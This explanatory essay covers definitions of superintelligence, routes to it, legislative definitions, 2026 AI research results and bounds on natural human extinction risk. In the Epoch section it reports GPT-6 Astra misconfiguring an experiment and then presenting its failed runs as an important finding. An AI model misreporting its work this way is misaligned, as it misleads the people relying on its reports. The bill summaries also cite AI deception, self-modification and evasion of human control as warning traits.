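If there are 30,000 experts, they do 300,000 years of work in ten years. An ASI that is ten times faster would have to outdo them within a year. A single expert-level mind could do that much thinking in a year if it ran 300,000 times faster than a person, and so could 300,000 copies running at normal speed if they cooperated perfectly. A higher-quality mind might need far less working time because it would have better ideas.

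Genewein and colleagues don't have to decide whether an ASI is an individual or a group, because the threshold is the same for both. One ASI might consist of millions of copies of a program, much as a present-day language model serves many users at once. If the threshold were the best human individual, it would matter a great deal whether one copy or all of them had to pass. Because the threshold is above large human groups, only the whole system's abilities matter. Similarly, the human result is the best that the experts could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a group of the ideal size.

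The requirement to be ten times faster needs an exception for experiments that cannot be sped up, and the phrase "virtually all tasks" leaves room for one. A bigger difficulty is that nobody will ever assemble 30,000 experts for ten years to run the comparison. To judge whether a system had passed, people would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its success on problems that had occupied whole research fields.

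Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter alternative, in which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because people working with AI may become far more capable, which could make the threshold much higher. They also leave a gap between AGI and ASI. They say a system at human-expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but it would not meet their threshold.

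### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or faster computing. Most match one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, though some match more than one.

| Advantage | What it allows | Closest form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
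| Internal processing speed | More steps of thought, or more at once | Speed, and possibly quality |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more information in mind | Quality |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a different computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Lossless replication | Copying a mind along with everything it has learned | Numbers |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Many copies learning from what each one does | Numbers, and possibly quality |

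Substrate independence doesn't fit Bostrom's classification because it isn't a way of thinking better. It lets a system gain speed by moving to faster hardware and survive the failure of the machine it runs on. Lossless replication fits only in part. Starting a thousand copies gives an advantage in numbers, but keeping a backup to restore later makes a system more durable without making it more intelligent. The classification leaves out durability, which would matter in a conflict between people and an AI.

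Quality superintelligence has the weakest support in the list. A larger memory would help with problems that have many interdependent parts, but none of the six advantages is a new mental faculty of the kind Bostrom imagined. This is partly because Genewein and colleagues chose advantages that increase with computing power, whereas a new faculty might depend more on a better design.

### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

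They describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time and reinforce one another.

The first path to superintelligence is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same results to a third. They multiply these to get growth in effective computing power of about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. A decade at that rate would be enough to run 10 billion copies of today's AI for every copy that can run now, though larger models might use up much of the increase. High-quality human text may also run out later this decade. Training on a model's own output can make today's systems worse, but AGI-level systems might produce better data.

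The second pathway is a paradigm change, meaning a method substantially different from training today's large models. It is the hardest to forecast because nobody can extrapolate from an idea that doesn't exist yet. The third is a superintelligent group of many AGI systems, formed either because someone organises them or because they organise themselves through something like a market.

In the fourth pathway, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The result could be hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and economic limits to slow this growth long before it becomes infinite, but say it is unknown at what point they would do so. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) covers the same four pathways and argues that the subject is moving from philosophical speculation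 to empirical research.

Some pathways could increase more than one of speed, numbers and quality. Recursive improvement could increase all three, and more computing power could make minds faster, larger or more numerous.

An ASI would still have limits. The speed of light limits how fast it could communicate, erasing information uses energy, and some mathematical questions have no computable answer. Imprecise measurements limit predictions, and building things takes time and materials. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are too general to settle most practical questions, such as whether an ASI could cure ageing. Some are less restrictive than they look. For instance, a problem that is practically unsolvable in the worst case may have good approximate answers that are easy to find in the cases that matter.

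### Definitions in public statements and laws

Researchers can define superintelligence in a way that leaves borderline cases undecided, but people subject to a prohibition need to know what they may not build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

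The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, so the wording fits both the lowest and the highest of the three yardsticks. That vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign. A March 2026 draft bill (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026) quotes the statement's demand in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres, which doesn't require anyone to decide where superintelligence begins.

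Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Before introducing the bill, they published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a threshold low enough to include AGI. It covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself sets a higher threshold, under which a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This still leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person, the best person or a group.

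Under the bill, a system also counts as a superintelligence if it is capable enough to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", as Cappelletti (2026) puts it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A system could meet this part of the definition even if it is not better than people at most things.

The bill sets its lowest threshold by banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, any one of which is enough. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help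 design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, and the sponsors' press release supports the argument. It stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides independent evidence on the first trait. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that automate research.

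A good reason to regulate precursors is that a law applying only once a superintelligence exists might come too late. The traits are sensible warning signs, but a ban based on them, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations, covers far more than the bill's title suggests.

The bill would separately pause work on "advanced AI", which, according to Stan, the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This threshold is easier to check than a capability, because a developer can count operations before knowing what a model can do, but it becomes outdated. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 4 × 10^23 operations and avoid the pause.

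An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defined artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to evade human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Aguirre likewise regards high autonomy as one of three essential properties of AGI, along with generality and intelligence. A highly intelligent system that only answered questions might fail both definitions but meet the first part of the Sanders–Casar definition, which does not mention autonomy in Stan's account.

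### Systems that meet one definition and fail another

A system can be superintelligent by one definition and not by another. The four imaginary systems below show how much the classifications differ.

| System | Morris and colleagues' Level 5 | Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Strong superintelligence | Sanders–Casar definition | Sanders–Casar precursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A generalist at the level of the median person | No | No | No | Unclear | Probably |
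| One copy, slightly better than the best person at everything, at human speed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A million cooperating copies of an expert-level system | Not copy by copy | Possibly | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| A narrow program that helps design biological weapons | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first system probably has a precursor trait because ordinary people can deceive one another, so an AI with ordinary human abilities could too. The third might surpass a large group of experts even though no single copy surpasses the best individual. Whether it reaches Level 5 depends on whether the evaluator treats the copies as one system, a decision Genewein and colleagues wanted to avoid.

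The thresholds can't be strictly ranked by difficulty unless they all assume the humans have the same technology. A scientist working with a powerful AI in 2026 might solve a problem that thousands of experts with 2010 technology could not. A new system could then outperform the large group from 2010 and still do worse than that one scientist.

For existential risk, the most important mismatch is between ability and danger. An AI that was poor at art, humour and most sciences but excellent at hacking, persuasion and biology would not meet Genewein and colleagues' threshold or reach Level 5 as a general system. But it would meet the second part of the Sanders–Casar definition if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Regulators would struggle to apply that part because no one can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. However, it is the only criterion in these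 definitions based directly on the harm a ban is meant to prevent.

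## What experiments and current AI systems show about the three forms

No AI system on the market in late 2026 meets the threshold for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, because none reliably outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. But researchers can measure on a smaller scale what a model gains from running faster, working in a team or thinking better. The best experiments test teams of different sizes, because researchers can easily run one copy of a model or a hundred. The most impressive evidence for better thinking comes from discoveries made in 2026, which were not controlled experiments.

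### Faster models

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. That is about 2,400 words a minute. The 168,000 volunteers in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal et al., 2018) typed 52 words a minute on average. The model writes about 46 times as fast as they typed, and about ten times as fast as people read. In a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the normal speed, it would write about 115 times as fast as they typed.

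These ratios are far below the 10,000-fold speedup in Bostrom's example of a brain emulation. They probably also overstate the difference in thinking speed, because people think faster than they type and models write out much of their reasoning. A model may produce thousands of words on a question that a person answers at a glance.

Fast modes are still useful evidence because they change the speed without changing the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that customers can run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. An hour of fast output therefore costs as much as an hour of output from five normal copies, which would together write twice as much. The fast copy is the better buy when each step depends on the last, or when five copies would waste more than half their effort on coordination.

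Differences in how long models take to finish a task are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times faster than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also improved the software through which the model operates a computer, and the newer model may need fewer steps.

The same problem affects a more dramatic comparison from October 2026. A widely used US cryptographic standard adopted in 2000 includes a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used to sign and protect data. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to derive the curves, but never explained where it got them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that one of the company's models had found the seeds' source. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve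 Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reported that the model took less than 30 minutes.

The seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that someone started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. He had organised a reward for the answer three years earlier. About half the valid seeds the generator produces are missing from the published list, and he still doesn't know why.

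Three years is about 50,000 times as long as half an hour, but that ratio overstates how much faster the model was than people. Nobody had worked on the question full-time for three years, and those who tried were probably looking in the wrong place. The story among cryptographers was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling English sentences, so Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* described the problem as a "password cracking challenge". Faridi notes that the Anthropic employee who gave the model the problem didn't mention this theory.

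Once someone suspects the clock, an ordinary computer can try every second in a two-year period as a starting point, about 63 million in all. The important step was therefore suspecting the clock, which a person could have done too. Anthropic could test how much the model benefited from not knowing the old story by running it many times and telling it the story in half of the runs.

### Teams and repeated attempts

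*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compares single AI agents with teams of agents in a controlled experiment. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Kim and colleagues tested one agent working alone and four ways of organising a team, using models from three developers and four sets of tasks, in 180 combinations. All the arrangements had the same tools and token budget.

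The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each item an agent crafts changes what it can make next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The messages between agents used up part of the budget, leaving less for planning. Teams also brought little or no benefit once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

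This supports Bostrom's expectation that groups do best on work that divides into parts. But the fixed budget removes the main practical advantage of adding copies, since more copies can use more computers. A company with a thousand idle processors could give each of a thousand copies the usual budget. The experiment is better evidence about how to divide a given amount of thinking than about what a very large group could do.

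Copies can also help without communicating. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had one model attempt each of a set of real software bugs 250 times. It fixed 15.9% of them on the first attempt and 56% in at least one of the 250. With that many attempts, it outperformed the best system of the time, which used stronger models and fixed 43% in a single attempt.

The formula that turns a yearly risk into a risk per century also applies to repeated attempts. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. With a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug per attempt, the model in Brown and colleagues' experiment would almost certainly have fixed all of them within 250 attempts. It failed on 44%, so its chance must have been tiny or zero on many bugs and much higher on others.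 More attempts help only with problems a model can occasionally solve, so solving the rest requires a better model.

Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Programmers can run tests on a bug fix, but many questions have no such check. Brown and colleagues also gave models mathematical word problems, and with 10,000 attempts at each, the correct answer appeared at least once for over 95% of the problems. But the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, stopped giving better results after a few hundred attempts.

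### Human groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether some human groups are generally more capable than others, as some individuals are. They gave a variety of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and also predicted how well a group would play draughts against a computer.

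The factor was only weakly correlated with the intelligence of a group's average member (0.15) or its cleverest member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were better at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation. If this is right, a group's organisation matters separately from its members' ability.

Later studies disagree. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups and equal turn-taking showed no benefit. *The structure of group task performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 samples with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for the factor. The way members worked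 together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

The last study is by far the largest, although its team included two of the original researchers. Its results suggest that a general group ability more likely than not exists, but the influence of individual intelligence is less settled. None of these studies measures how far a group can surpass a person, because the factor describes differences between groups. The factor was also found in small groups working together for a few hours, which is very different from thousands of experts cooperating for years.

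### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers some of the clearest evidence that a machine can think better as well as faster. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million.

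A program that searches a thousandth as many positions as its opponent and still wins must be choosing or evaluating them better. But the comparison doesn't hold computation fixed, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips and did far more arithmetic on each position.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, investigated whether AlphaZero had ideas that people lacked. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the plans it preferred from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that were more typical of its games than of human games. They also checked that each concept could be taught, by using example positions to train an earlier version of the network that lacked it.

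Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions that used the same concepts, and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. Some of AlphaZero's plans, such as giving up material for an advantage that appeared much later, seemed odd by the usual principles of chess.

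The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, a short session seems to have taught something to players who had spent their lives on chess. The result supports a modest kind of quality advantage, in which a machine finds good ideas that experts had missed but can learn. It can't show whether AlphaZero also has ideas too deep for people, because the researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network.

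AlphaZero's judgement also came from a great deal of experience, so speed and numbers during training produced what looks like quality during a match. It played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours of training. A grandmaster who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

### Mathematics, computing and cryptography in 2026

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every condition in the formula, where each condition mentions three variables. With *n* variables, checking every choice of values takes about 2^*n* steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis was that,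 for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, no method could take fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps.

The new algorithms do. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the time is at most

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

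where O hides a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

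This is better evidence for quality than the search for the seeds, because specialists had studied the hypothesis for 27 years and the problem required an idea for a new algorithm, with no list of possible answers to check. People could understand the idea once it was found, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days. As with the grandmasters, the machine's advantage was in finding the idea first. Specialists may also have had little reason to look for it, because much of their work assumed that no such algorithm existed.

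The discovery has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its fastest algorithm only does exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every hard problem. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the improvement disappears.

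The refutation was one of many results that autumn. OpenAI had already released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The solutions included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another central question about hard computational problems. Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. If the 372 are all of its successes, OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700 problems. The results therefore reflect the scale of the effort as well as the model's ability.

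Fortnow doubts that AI will soon settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with solutions that are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says solving it needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". He repeated the warning in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis left P versus NP as, in his view, the biggest open problem in mathematics. This is an expert opinion about the limits of quality in current systems, but his forecast deserves only moderate weight because he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

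Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview. One exploits a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, in The Next Web, reports that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and halved the strength of the key, and that the AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It puts the cost of each project at about $100,000.

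### Which form deserves the credit

The HAWK attack's $100,000 bill suggests that it relied on many copies working at once. One copy writing for 60 hours at Opus 5's speed would produce about 11 million tokens, which would cost roughly $460 at Fable 5.2's price. A stronger model may cost several times more, and rereading long documents adds to the bill, but it would still be hard to spend $100,000 with only a few copies.

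People also helped. Willison (2026) quotes the instructions Anthropic's researchers gave the model, including their complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". They kept pushing it towards a publishable result and refused to let it switch to easier targets. Without that persistence, the same model at the same speed might have found nothing.

The 14 million tokens used to produce the 3-SAT algorithm are even harder to interpret, because the total would be the same whether one copy developed a long argument or a hundred copies tried different ideas and one succeeded. A typist would need nearly two working years to write that much, roughly 10 million words. At Opus 5's speed, a single copy would need about three days, and a hundred copies would need 44 minutes. Anthropic also used several copies for the formal proof. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was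 Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that models wrote the proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it.

Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis at almost the same time, which makes a single lucky attempt a less likely explanation. Each model might have been good enough to find the idea fairly reliably, or the companies might equally have made so many attempts that both succeeded despite a small chance on each attempt.

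A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A developer could choose 50 unsolved problems in advance, some divisible and some sequential, agree to report every failure, and then make the comparisons below.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What a difference would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy with 14 million tokens, or a hundred separate copies with 140,000 each | Model and total computation | Long thought against many attempts |
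| A hundred separate copies, or a hundred that exchange messages | Model, team size and total computation | Organisation |
| A weaker model with more tokens, or a stronger one with fewer | Team size and total computation | Quality |
| Normal mode or fast mode, with a deadline | Model, team size and time allowed | Speed |

The third comparison needs unequal token budgets because a larger model usually does more computation per token. To test speed, the experimenter instead has to fix the time and let the computation vary. A fast copy can do more thinking before a deadline, but if total computation is fixed and there is no deadline, it only reaches the same answer sooner.

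The effects of team size, model and speed might also depend on one another, since working in a team may improve a strong model's results and worsen a weak one's. Testing every combination of three team sizes, two models and two speeds would require 12 arrangements, or 6,000 runs with 50 problems and ten repetitions of each. At 14 million tokens a run and Fable 5.2's normal price, the output would cost about $3.4 million, which a leading developer could afford. Kim and colleagues have already run a study close to this design, but its tasks were far easier than open problems in mathematics.

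Even a perfect version of the experiment would only explain performance after training. As AlphaZero shows, a developer can use more computation in training to get a better model, which then needs fewer attempts. A developer could still use the experiment's results to decide whether to spend the next dollar on more copies, faster copies or a better model.

### Performance on ordinary work

A superintelligence has to be general, but mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because, unlike most office work, it has an automatic way to check results. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

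The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

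The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Running GPT-6 Astra faster would have produced the same mistake sooner, and running many copies of it might have repeated the mistake in each one.

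Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models often stopped at their first attempt, so asking for several attempts might help. But they also preferred their own output to better human work, so a team of copies would find it hard to pick out its best result.

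No model passed partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues say they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look difficult. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation.

The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, gives a similar picture. It measures how often an AI's work on paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. Its work still fell short on most projects, though newer models may do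 better.

Abilities vary even within technical work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Current models can surpass experts on some problems that took decades of effort and still fail at work that a competent employee does every week.

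## What humanity's long survival says about natural extinction risk

No superintelligence has existed, so there is no record of how often one harms people, but *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this survival record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to calculate an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together.

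Estimating natural extinction risk from humanity's survival record doesn't require a list of hazards. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on gives too low a total if the list leaves something out. The survival record covers even hazards nobody has thought of, because they too could have caused our extinction during the past 200,000 years.

### From years survived to a yearly limit

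Suppose the chance of extinction in any one year is a constant, μ. The chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − μ)^*t*. When μ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−μ*t*), where e is about 2.718. A constant rate is a simplification, but studies of how long fossil species lasted suggest it is a reasonable one.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. At 1 in 100 million a year, it is 99.8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this very low rate as a baseline and ask how much less likely humanity's survival would be at higher rates. The answer is the higher rate's relative likelihood, *L*. Since survival is almost certain at the baseline, *L* is practically equal to e^(−μ*t*), which gives

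μ = ln(1/*L*) / *t*

For a relative likelihood of one in a million, dividing ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, by 200,000 years gives a limit of 6.9 × 10^−5 a year, or 1 in 14,000. For one in ten, the limit is 1.2 × 10^−5 a year, or 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.12%. Ord (2015) similarly put the risk from all natural causes at less than 1% a century, and probably less than 0.1%, in the talk *Will we cause our own extinction?*

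The limit gets tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Years survived | One-in-ten limit, per year | One-in-a-million limit, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
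| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

Several species of *Homo* died out during the 2 million years covered by the last row, so the record of the genus is better evidence about whether some kind of human survives than about whether a particular species does.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The rate that best fits the record is zero, because a species that cannot go extinct is certain to survive. The probability that a rate is right depends on how plausible it seemed beforehand as well as on its relative likelihood, so a relative likelihood of one in ten does not mean a 10% chance of being right. Suppose someone believes the true rate is either 1 in 87,000 or close to zero. If they start with even odds, the record should move them to ten to one against the higher rate, and if they start at ten to one in its favour,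 it should move them to even odds. The one-in-a-million limit is much harder to dispute, because a person would have to start at a million to one in favour of a rate of 1 in 14,000 to end up with even odds.

A best estimate therefore requires a starting assumption. Treating all extinction rates as equally plausible at first gives an average estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year, while treating each power of ten between 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion as equally plausible gives about 1 in 1.6 million from the same survival record.

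### Checks against other species

Estimates of the natural extinction rate of mammals from fossils run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Several other estimates for mammals and primates are lower. The limit of 1 in 87,000 corresponds to 11.5 extinctions per million species-years, well above all these estimates.

Hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out faster than most mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, a median of 620,000 years implies a yearly extinction chance of ln 2 / 620,000, or about 1 in 890,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that our own lineage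 probably drove some of these species extinct, which would be an early case of human-caused risk.

These comparisons support the looser limits better than the tightest one. The highest mammal estimate exceeds the limit of 1 in 870,000 derived from the genus *Homo*, and the uncorrected hominin figure nearly equals that limit. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. The 1 in 87,000 figure is more defensible for comparing natural with human-caused risk.

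### What the limit covers

The limit applies to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. If the rate has varied, the formula limits only its average, and a sharp rise in the past century would barely change an average over 2,000 centuries. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects to the whole method because, he argues, civilisation has changed too much for the distant past to be a guide.

Besides helping diseases spread, modern conditions could make other natural hazards worse. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Even so, the limit is useful. Anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think modern life has made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times under the tightest limit. Most of that risk would then come from human activity.

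Humanity's long survival is also poor evidence about whether a natural disaster could permanently end civilisation, because early humans had no civilisation to lose. Starting the record when farming began, roughly 10,000 years ago, gives a one-in-ten limit of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, for a permanent worldwide collapse from natural causes.

### Observation selection effects

Only a species that has survived long enough to produce scientists can study its own past. If that always takes a very long time, every scientist will find a long record of survival, even those whose ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. This possible distortion of the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

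To estimate its size, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step called observerhood, which a species reaches when it can collect and analyse data on its own survival. They then calculate how likely a 200,000-year record of survival is among species that reach observerhood before dying out. That likelihood depends on when species tend to reach observerhood.

| Model | When observers appear | Effect on the limit |
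| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, constant rate | By chance, with the same probability each year | Raises it by less than a factor of two |
| One step, rising rate | By chance, but more easily as time passes, perhaps because populations grow | Modest, unless early observers are almost impossible |
| Several steps | After a series of chance developments in tools, language or culture | Modest, unless early observers are almost impossible |
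| Fixed time | After exactly τ years | Can remove it completely |

In the constant-rate model, the effect is largest when observers take extremely long to appear on average. The relative likelihood then approaches (1 + μ*t*) × e^(−μ*t*). The one-in-ten limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The change is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose observers take a million years to appear on average, while extinction comes after 1,000 years on average. Nearly every species will die out first. The rare exceptions will typically have produced observers within about 1,000 years, so those observers will find a record of survival about that long. If observers take two steps to appear instead of one, the record will still be only about 2,000 years. Humanity's record is 200,000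 years, which would be very surprising at such a high extinction rate.

This reasoning fails if early observers are nearly impossible. For example, under the several-step model, a record of about 200,000 years can be typical even at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, but only if there are about 16 slow steps. With that many steps, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

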